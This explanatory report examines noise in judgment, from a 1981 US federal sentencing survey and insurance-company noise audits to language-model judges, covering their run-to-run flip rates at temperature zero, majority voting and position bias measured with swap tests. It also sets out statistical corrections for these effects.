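Percentages like these depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose. Suppose every judge in the small example had given 10 more years in case 3. The judges would disagree as much as before, but noise would fall from 54% of the total variation to 8% because the cases would differ more. The 1981 survey used extreme values for every factor, which probably made the figures in the case column larger than they would be for ordinary offenders.

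Comparing noise in years is safer. Dividing the sums of squares for prison terms by the number of sentences (208 × 16 = 3,328) and taking square roots gives level noise of about 2.7 years, pattern noise of 3.4 and system noise of 4.3. The average sentence was seven years. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of a later book by Kahneman and others, puts the average difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years in what appears to be the same survey. That is less than system noise of 4.3 years would imply if the sentences followed a bell curve, probably because squaring gives a few very long sentences a large effect on system noise.

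Some of the pattern noise came from identifiable differences of opinion. Clancy and colleagues traced 22.8 of the 34 percentage points to differences in how much weight judges gave to six features of the case. About half of this (11.7 points) concerned the offence, since judges disagreed about how much worse robbery was than fraud. Some of the 22.8 points would have appeared even if the judges had varied at random. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent comparisons, so chance alone would give each feature about a fifteenth of the 34 points, or 2.3. Only the offence and the offender's record (4.8 points) clearly exceeded that.

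The researchers also converted each sentence into a single severity score, using the judge's own ratings of how harsh various punishments were. The judge accounted for 65% of the variation in these scores. This figure is less useful because two judges who imposed identical sentences would count as disagreeing if one considered the sentence harsher.

Each judge decided each case only once, so Clancy and colleagues could not separate a judge's day-to-day variation, or occasion noise, from disagreement between judges. The 21% and the 34% already include occasion noise. If a judge would have given five years on Monday but gave seven on Tuesday, the seven is in the data, and the extra two years count as disagreement with other judges. Because they could not measure this variation, Clancy and colleagues inferred that real disparity was probably greater than their figures, but that doesn't follow.

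Other professionals' judgments vary a good deal between occasions. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days. Each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

### The company audits

Kahneman and colleagues then described audits of two unnamed financial services organisations. At a similar firm, a customer had accidentally sent the same application to two offices, received very different quotes and taken the business to a competitor. The audits deliberately recreated this situation by having the same cases assessed separately.

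Managers of the professional teams wrote several realistic case files. About 70 employees in one organisation and 50 in the other then spent about half a day on two to four cases, putting a dollar value on each as they would in their normal work. Everyone took part on the same day so that no one could hear about the exercise in advance. The organisers did not mention that they were studying consistency, and in one organisation they told employees that the aim was to understand their professional thinking.

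The researchers measured disagreement with a noise index, which is the difference between two judgments divided by their average. If one employee says $600 and another $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800 and the index is 50%. For each case, they calculated the index for every pair of employees and averaged the results.

Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average index was 48% in one organisation (34% to 62% across six cases) and 60% in the other (46% to 70% across four). Experience made little difference, with averages of 46% and 62% among employees who had at least five years in the job.

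The 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made such results widely known. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, reports that the median difference at an insurance company was 55% among underwriters, who set the price of a policy, and 43% among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. A 55% difference means one underwriter might quote $725 and another $1,275 for the same policy. The three authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts. The median answer was 10%, or quotes of $950 and $1,050.

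These errors are expensive because they do not cancel out. A quote that is too high loses the customer, and one that is too low loses money on the policy. One executive informally estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. The audit itself could not have produced such an estimate, because nobody knew the right price for each policy.

The noise index is easy to explain to executives and allows comparisons between cases of very different value, but it measures only total disagreement. If the index is 55%, the company can't tell whether some underwriters consistently set high premiums, which training or a simple adjustment might fix, or whether each underwriter sees different risks in different customers. To find out, it has to separate level noise from pattern noise. The book concludes that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of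 interactions" (quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib). The 1981 survey fits this for prison terms, where pattern noise² was about 1.6 times level noise², but not for supervised time, where level noise was larger.

### What an audit can show without the right answer

None of these calculations used a correct sentence or price, which is useful because the right answer is often unavailable. For example, a lender almost never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

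A noise audit cannot detect an error that all the judges share. If A, B and C had each added three years to every sentence, the noise figures would have been the same. A group of language models that all overrate confident answers would also look consistent.

An audit cannot identify the best judge either. In case 3, A gave 5 years while B and C gave 9 and 10, but A may be the only one who was right.

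Low noise is therefore not enough to recommend a way of deciding. Suppose the right sentences in the small example are the case averages of 4, 6 and 8 years. The judges' mean squared error is then 3.11, all of it noise. A rule that gave every offender 10 years would have no noise, but its mean squared error would be 18.67. A rule that gave everyone six years would have an error of 2.67, lower than the judges', even though it ignores the facts of the case. Both rules would get a perfect consistency score in an audit, and nobody could tell which was better without knowing the right sentences.

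An audit establishes a minimum amount of error. If two underwriters quote $725 and $1,275 for the same policy, at least one of them is off by $275 or more, whatever the right price is. Mean squared error is bias² plus noise², so reducing noise reduces it as long as bias stays the same.

### Thin cases

Federal judges normally read a detailed report on the offender before sentencing, but the judges in the 1981 survey had only seven facts. They may have filled the gaps with different assumptions. If so, they would have disagreed less with a fuller report.

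Clancy and colleagues replied that, according to earlier research, people who make sentencing and parole decisions rely on no more than about five factors or groups of factors. They also compared their results with an analysis of real sentences. In both, prior record had the largest effect on prison terms. The other three factors (age, role in the crime and plea) ranked in the same order for robbery and in a slightly different order for fraud. This is good evidence that the average judge treated the cards much like real cases, but it is little evidence about whether judges would disagree less with more information. The researchers advised readers to treat their figures as indications, not precise measures of real disparity.

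For an earlier study, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent judges full presentence reports based largely on 20 real cases. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, sentences for the same case often differed by several years, and in one case the harshest and most lenient were more than 17 years apart. So fuller files do not remove the disagreement, though they may reduce it. The company audits are less open to this objection because managers wrote the files to resemble ordinary work.

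Real sentences avoid the problem of artificial cases, but judges don't all hear the same cases. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, an analysis of data up to the end of 2020 by a research centre at Syracuse University, found that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of the country's federal courthouses. Different caseloads may explain some of that gap. Even if caseloads were comparable, comparing medians would mainly reveal level noise. A judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can have the same median as a colleague who does the opposite, even though each defendant's sentence depends on which of them hears the case.

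### Legitimate disagreement

Noise is unwanted variation, but some people would say that disagreement among judges is not always unwanted, because two judges may have thought hard about punishment and reached different conclusions. In the 1981 survey, a majority of judges named the same main goal for the sentence in only four of the 16 cases (general deterrence in three and rehabilitation in one). Among 116 judges who answered a longer set of questions, opinions, background and region accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Judges who attached more importance to keeping offenders off the streets gave longer terms, and those who described themselves as liberal gave shorter ones.

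Principled disagreement between judges should be stable over time. *Sentencing Disparity* (McFatter, 1986) tested this by having nine state judges in Louisiana and Texas sentence the same offenders on two occasions. For most of the 13 crimes, the disparity came mainly from judges' inconsistency with themselves. Nine judges are too few to settle the matter, but that kind of variation is hard to defend as a difference of principle. The Federal Judicial Center's study also gives the objection little support, because its judges' disagreements about how to treat some of the issues in the cases had no noticeable effect on the extent of disparity.

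Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback reviewed research on sentencing before the guidelines and concluded that differences in judges' philosophies were the main source of unwarranted disparity. The large disagreement over robbery and fraud in the 1981 survey also looks more like a difference of opinion than an effect of mood. The evidence doesn't allow a confident estimate of how much of the noise came from principled differences.

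The reason judges differ may not matter much to a defendant, since the court assigns the judge and a sincere philosophy can add as many years to a sentence as a bad mood. Whether such variation is acceptable depends on what the system is for. The U.S. Sentencing Commission points out that "similar offenders should receive similar sentences" is an incomplete rule until someone decides which similarities count, and that depends on the purposes of punishment. Congress considered differences in judges' philosophies a source of unwarranted disparity, and in 1984 it created the commission to write binding guidelines. According to strategy+business, variation among sentences then fell significantly, but disparity doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

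## Repeated runs of the same language-model judge

Researchers can measure occasion noise in an LLM judge by rerunning the same input and recording the baseline flip rate, which they could not do in the 1981 survey of federal judges. Several recent studies have found that this rate is above zero even when the model version is fixed and the temperature is set to zero, contrary to what many developers assume, though the studies' estimates differ widely.

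### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*)

Here *sᵢ* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, the only plausible tokens are "A" and "B", and the score for A is 0.85 higher. At temperature 1 the software picks A 70% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it picks A 85% of the time. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so repeated runs would produce the same text if the scores never changed.

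The scores do change slightly, because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and the order of addition can depend on how many users' requests the server processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the small differences build up through the model's layers and from token to token until they can change the output. The user can't see or control the other requests, so the result looks random.

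Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the computation so that the order of addition didn't depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test, this change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

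A model's top token seems to change between runs only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing.

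Even a rate this low matters for a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict. If each token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a 300-token explanation would change somewhere in about 45% of runs (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). Most of these changes would not affect the verdict, but in a close case a different early word can lead to a different argument.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much this affects verdicts. The four judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of which is among today's strongest models. They assessed answers from ten models or versions, some of which were also judges. Each judge ran ten times at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. Ayyagari generated the answers once and reused them, so only the judging could vary.

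Two of the three benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), use pairwise judging. The judge compares each contestant's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and returns a win for either side or a tie. On MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10.

Ayyagari's per-item flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on an item. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge prefers A in seven runs and B in three, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, so the flip rate for that item is 47%. If only one run differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, and the flip rate is 20%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a change from a win to a loss.

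Most items have a flip rate of zero. The average flip rate over all items equals the share of items on which the judge's verdict ever changes between runs, multiplied by the average flip rate on those items (the conditional flip rate). Gemini's verdict changed on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, with a conditional flip rate of 39.6%, which gives an overall rate of 4.9%.

| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | Conditional flip rate, Arena-Hard | MT-Bench lead changes |
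|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% | 14.71% |

The last column gives the chance that, between two runs, a different model leads on a question or a lead becomes a tie. It covers only the opening questions of MT-Bench's two-part conversations, because the judges saw the follow-up questions without the earlier exchange.

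The conditional rates are all close to 40%, but they are little help in understanding the judges. If the splits on items where a judge's verdict changed between runs were spread evenly from 1–9 to 9–1, the average would be 40.7%. The same calculation gives 50% for five runs and 37% for twenty, so the rate also depends on the number of runs. The judges differed mainly in how many items had any change of verdict at all.

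It is less clear that the large difference between Haiku and the other judges comes from the models themselves. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored replies to repeated requests. Stored replies would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and the platform may have returned them more often for some judges than for others. Haiku was also far less consistent in a pilot, where it compared two Gemini models' answers to 80 Arena-Hard prompts and changed its verdict in 2.9% of run pairs, 22 times its rate in the main study. The pilot used different pairs of answers and a looser verdict format, either of which could have contributed to the higher rate. Gemini's rate may be unusual too, because Ayyagari limited the model's reasoning to the minimum the platform allowed.

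Ayyagari had no access to the servers and did not isolate the causes of the variation. The study lists three hypotheses from earlier work: rounding that changes with batch size, differences between machines, and the way some models send each token through only part of their network, a choice that can depend on other users' requests.

### From unstable verdicts to stable rankings

Gemini's unstable verdicts had little effect on its rankings of models. Ayyagari measured top-K instability, the share of run pairs in which the set of the best K models changes. Gemini's was zero for the top one, three and five models. Lower in the ranking, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which won 39.6% and 39.3% of their AlpacaEval comparisons, changed places in four of the ten runs.

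Averaging over prompts explains this stability. If a model wins a comparison with probability *p* and otherwise loses, two runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. A flip rate of 4.94% therefore means an average variance of 0.0247. Over 500 prompts, the standard deviation of the win rate is √(0.0247/500), or about 0.7 percentage points. Rerunning Gemini will seldom reorder two models unless their win rates are very close.

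The other judges' rankings were less stable. On Arena-Hard, the top three changed in 51 to 62% of run pairs for Sonnet 4.5 (depending on how exact ties are broken), and the top five changed in 53% for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's top five changed in 36 to 56% of run pairs, despite a flip rate of 0.13%, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. The top-ranked model never changed for any judge.

A ranking that stays the same across reruns can still order models whose order the data don't establish. Ayyagari tested adjacency separability, which is whether the data can establish which of two neighbouring models in the ranking is better. The test used a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of prompts. Each repetition drew 500 prompts at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 500, took one of the ten runs for each, and recalculated the scores. Ayyagari counted two neighbours as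 inseparable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 repetitions.

With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were inseparable on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari averaged the judge's ten runs to remove its variation, and neither count changed. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, run-to-run variation added at most one inseparable pair. The main problem is that 500 or 805 prompts are a small sample of everything people might ask. For a model that wins 70% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, the choice of prompts contributes a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 from rerunning the judge.

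Run-to-run noise can matter more when models' scores are closer together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a GPT-4o mini judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the usual gap between neighbouring models was about the same size.

### Why other studies report much more variation

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o mini's runs and 13.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on the question. The rate varied widely by question. GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on eight questions and GPT-4.1 mini never did on ten, but each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of runs differed from its most common verdict.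 On one reasoning question the rate was 56%, which could exceed half because the judges were also allowed to declare a tie.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each at temperature 0.6. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a judge answers "yes" 95% of the time, two unrelated runs would agree on 90.5% of cases, so 90% agreement would give an alpha slightly below zero.

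For judgments of whether a summary was faithful to an article, alpha across repeated runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. For comparisons of chatbots' answers from MT-Bench, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Different people judging the same conversations had an alpha of 0.48, so Qwen 3's runs agreed with each other only slightly more than people did.

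These results use different definitions of disagreement, so they need converting before they can be compared. A judge that splits 70 to 30 departs from its usual verdict 30% of the time, but two of its runs differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Applying this formula to Yagubyan's figures for individual questions gives about 18% and 19%. By this calculation, closer to one in five verdicts would change on a rerun, rather than the roughly one in seven that Yagubyan reports. For Qwen 3, three runs disagreed in 38.7% of cases. If every disagreement was a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs differed each time, so two runs differ about 26% of the time (38.7% × 2/3). Any three-way splits would make this rate higher.

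| Study | Judge | Temperature | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 5% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | about 18%, 19% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3, on MT-Bench | 0.6 | at least 26% |

Temperature accounts for much of the gap. When Yagubyan set it to zero, the share of runs that differed from the usual verdict fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the sampling temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge.

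How close the cases are probably matters as well. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, whereas many of Ayyagari's comparisons set a much newer model against an old GPT-4. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives direct evidence that close calls are less stable. It tested a judge that outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

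Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the figures are not pure baseline flip rates. Some of the changes may reflect position bias (a preference for an answer because of where it appears). If the runs at temperature zero were shuffled too, a judge that always chose the first answer would have seemed to choose between the two answers at random.

### What a majority vote recovers

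An obvious remedy is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict with probability 0.7, there are only two possible verdicts, and the runs are independent. A majority of five runs gives the usual verdict if three, four or five of them do:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The benefit depends heavily on how close the case is:

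| Chance of usual verdict in one run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

In the last row, it would take about 270 runs to reach 0.95.

Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to match it with 95% probability. But these figures are averages over all the questions, about half of which hardly needed repeating. For the 15 less stable questions, 15 runs matched the majority with only 90% probability, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%. A developer who uses 11 runs for every question will waste most of them on the easy questions and still have too few for the hard ones.

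Voting can also improve accuracy. On the summary task, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured accuracy against human labels, with both labels weighted equally. Qwen 3 scored 79.4% on an average single run, 80.6% with a majority vote of three runs, and 79.2% with random sampling turned off. The other two judges also did best with voting. This may be because voting draws on several lines of reasoning, while a judge with sampling turned off follows only one. The researchers conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the evidence is weak because every judge lost less than one percentage point compared with a single run.

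A majority vote over repeated runs recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong no matter how many runs are used. If the judge prefers the worse answer in 70% of runs, a single run is right 30% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs is right only 8% of the time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges scored essays consistently, but the best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained human raters on only one of four sets. The paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

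Running one judge repeatedly also doesn't show what another judge would decide. Ayyagari listed 15 rankings one might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Verdicts also changed with the wording of the instructions. When Yagubyan rephrased the prompt without meaning to change the task, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of those were probably close enough to go either way.

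### One case instead of hundreds

For a benchmark, extra runs are often less useful than extra prompts, because averaging over hundreds of verdicts already removes most of the run-to-run noise. A person whose dispute or application gets a single verdict does not benefit from this averaging. If the judge would decide for that person in 70% of runs, they have a 30% chance of an unfavourable decision, even if its verdicts on other cases hardly ever change between runs. The judge's overall flip rate measures only how common such unstable cases are.

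Running the judge several times on the same case helps, partly because a split vote shows that the case is close and may need a human decision. Agreement among a few runs is weaker evidence that the case is clear, because a judge that splits 70 to 30 on a case will still return the same verdict five times in a row about 17% of the time.

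## Answer position and case order in language-model judging

Rerunning the same input cannot expose position bias, so researchers use the swap test. Zheng and colleagues ran it in 2023, as did Peiyi Wang and colleagues in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. Both found that order alone could change a verdict. Researchers have since studied other kinds of order, such as the order of lists in a grading rubric and the order of cases when a judge handles several at once.

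### What a swap test measures

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. In 76 pairs, the same answer wins both times. In 18 pairs, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in 6 pairs it picks whichever comes second.

- Inconsistency: 18 + 6 = 24% of pairs
- Net first-position preference: 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points

If the 24 inconsistent pairs had split 12 and 12, the inconsistency would have been the same but the net preference would have been zero. Position could still have had an effect, because the judge might favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4.1 mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, too few to establish an overall preference. Yet position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29, so the direction of the effect probably varied between questions.

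Some studies report direction on a different scale. Norman and colleagues measure how far the first answer's share of all verdicts is from one half. In the example, the first answer wins 76 + 2 × 18 = 112 of the 200 verdicts, or 56%, so their measure would be 0.06, which is half the net preference. Their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, equivalent to net preferences of 0.4 to 38 points.

Swapping the answers also means rerunning the judge, so the inconsistency rate reflects both position and chance. If position had no effect, A would win with the same probability *p* in either order, and the two verdicts would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. If the judge can also declare a tie, the maximum is 67%. A higher rate of inconsistency must come at least partly from position.

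### A model of position bias

The usual model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins:

log-odds that A wins = θ + β when A comes first

log-odds that A wins = θ − β when A comes second

Here θ is the judge's preference for A over B apart from position, and β is its preference for the first position. A negative β means the judge favours the second position.

Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so:

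θ = (1.39 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.90

β = (1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49

With no position effect, A would win about 71% of the time, which is the probability that corresponds to log-odds of 0.90.

If A had always come first, the tester would know only that θ + β = 1.39. A could be much better and the judge unbiased (θ = 1.39, β = 0), or the answers could be equally good and the judge could favour the first position (θ = 0, β = 1.39). Both explanations predict that A wins 80% of the time, so a million more verdicts in the same order could not distinguish them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* and show that judging the same pair in both orders solves the problem. Position bias is unusual because it can be separated from answer quality in this way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that a statistical model cannot do the same for a bias towards some property of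 the answer itself, so a "correction" for such a bias depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

Swapping every pair is not always necessary. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model but gives each contestant a single score, so θ for a pair is the difference between two scores. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z. The three log-odds are X − Y + β, Y − Z + β and X − Z + β. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves β. This works only if the judge's preferences add up across contestants, an assumption that a direct swap does not require.

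Many benchmarks instead compare every contestant with one baseline model. If the baseline always comes first, no such combination exists and β cannot be estimated. Under this statistical model, the contestants' ranking does not change, because position shifts all their log-odds by the same amount. Whether a contestant beats the baseline remains uncertain.

The model also explains why swap tests give such different results on different material. If a judge always picks the answer it rates as more likely to be better, a swap changes the verdict only when |θ| < |β|. The same position preference will therefore change more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues note in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) that Lin Shi and colleagues argued in *Judging the Judges* (2025) that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position bias, but the difference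 in their length does not.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different strength, and in the hard set all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were inconsistent for 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. For the chat version of GPT-5, the figures were 14% and 44%. They counted a change from a win to a tie as inconsistent, which probably matters most in the hard set. Human graders were inconsistent on 15% and 33% of pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures also include disagreement between people.

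### Position effects in recent judges

Zhang and colleagues estimated β for three judges that compared summaries of news articles in both orders at temperature zero. Their β is half the size of β in the model above, so the table doubles their figures. The third column shows how often the second summary would win, excluding ties, if the judge had no preference except for position. The last two columns give the number of pairs in which the judge chose the same position both times.

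| Judge | β | Second summary wins | Chose first twice | Chose second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.14 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

DeepSeek's effect is small enough that the true value could be zero. Haiku's is very large, although Haiku was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's reruns. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, but together they show that little can be inferred about a judge's position bias from its repeatability.

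GPT-4o mini leaned towards the second summary here, but in Yagubyan's test there were 21 of 29 questions on which it usually chose the first answer. A published β therefore describes a judge used with a particular prompt and kind of material, and a developer with a different task should measure β again.

Feng and colleagues also ran three judges on a sample of 1,120 pairs. Inconsistency was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Only Llama's rate is above the 67% limit, so Llama must have responded to answer position. Chance could in principle explain the other two rates.

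*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts only pairs in which the judge picked the same position twice, a rate that cannot exceed 50% by chance. The rate was 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 78.7% for GPT-4o mini on another, so position clearly affected both judges.

Answer order has affected newer models much less, at least on ordinary questions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and measured how often the verdict changed, minus how often it changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both from 2024. It was at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

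The subtraction can understate the effect when a judge wavers. In the pair where A wins 80% of the time when first and 60% when second, a swap changes the verdict 44% of the time:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

Two runs in the same order differ 32% of the time with A first and 48% with A second, or 40% on average. The excess is only 4 points, although position changes A's chance of winning by 20 points. In general, the excess for a pair is the square of the change in probability (0.2² = 0.04). Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too low, but they consider the difference small because most of their judges nearly always repeated their verdicts. Two of the five newer judges repeated only about 91% of their verdicts, so their position effects could be somewhat larger than reported.

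Even so, a drop from 21 points or more to 6 or less is too large to be an artefact of the measure. It is less certain that the improvement extends to long answers or very close ones. The GPT-5.2 result is a reason for caution, although GPT-5.2 is older than the five models Lukassen and colleagues tested.

Position bias is also common in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Lukassen and colleagues found it in all eight they tested, with an excess of up to 24 points. Two of the eight are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias as an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation. At the median, typed decision models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges, so developers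 may well adopt them for large jobs.

### What the remedies leave unfixed

Telling the judge to ignore the order is the easiest remedy, but it isn't reliable. Lukassen and colleagues included that instruction in every prompt, and all eight typed decision models were still biased.

**Averaging both orders** prevents either answer from benefiting from its position, but it doubles the number of model calls. In the 80% and 60% example, the average is 70%, close to the 71% the model gives without a position effect. For the typed decision models, averaging changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

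The average is less informative when the position effect is large. Suppose a judge with Haiku's β of −4.70 would prefer A 88% of the time if position had no effect (θ = 2). A wins 6% of the time when it comes first and 99.9% when it comes second, so the average is 53%, which makes the judge look almost indifferent despite its strong preference for A. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate θ directly instead of averaging the probabilities.

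**Calling disagreements ties** is Zheng and colleagues' conservative rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. In the 80% and 60% example, A would win 48% of the time, B would win 8%, and the rest would be ties. The rule protects against wins that depend on position, but it gives the same label to two equally good answers and to a pair the judge assessed inconsistently. With a judge like Haiku in the summary test, most verdicts would become ties. In a dispute, someone has to win, so a disagreement between the two orders is more useful as a signal to involve a person.

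**Statistical correction** uses many comparisons to estimate β and remove its effect. BayesJudge updates its estimate of β as verdicts arrive. It also estimates each human rater's typical errors and returns the probabilities that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are tied. In simulated data with a known β, its estimate settled near the true value only when the data included both orders.

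DIAL first estimates each judge's β and its scores for the contestants with the position effect removed. It then looks for the pattern of scores that the judges share and adjusts that pattern to fit a limited number of human comparisons. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weighting would predict human comparisons left out of the fit. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. In one test with five order-sensitive judges, they kept nearly all the pairs in one order and added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, but DIAL remained stable.

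Both methods assume that a judge has one β for all questions, an assumption that Yagubyan's results cast doubt on. The methods can repair a ranking, but they cannot determine whether position decided a particular verdict. They also do not settle whose preferences the result should match. In BayesJudge, adding a language-model judge to the human ratings raised accuracy in predicting experts' choices from 44% to 65%, but lowered accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' choices from 69% to 42%.

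**Training** can make a judge more consistent. Feng and colleagues compared six models trained for judging with the general models they were built from. On close answers, five of the six had 21% to 35% less inconsistency, and one had 10% more. The best of them was still inconsistent on 44% of pairs. Inconsistency also fell by 16% when a general model wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair. The measure combines random variation and position bias, so these gains could come from a reduction in either or both.

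### The order of a rubric

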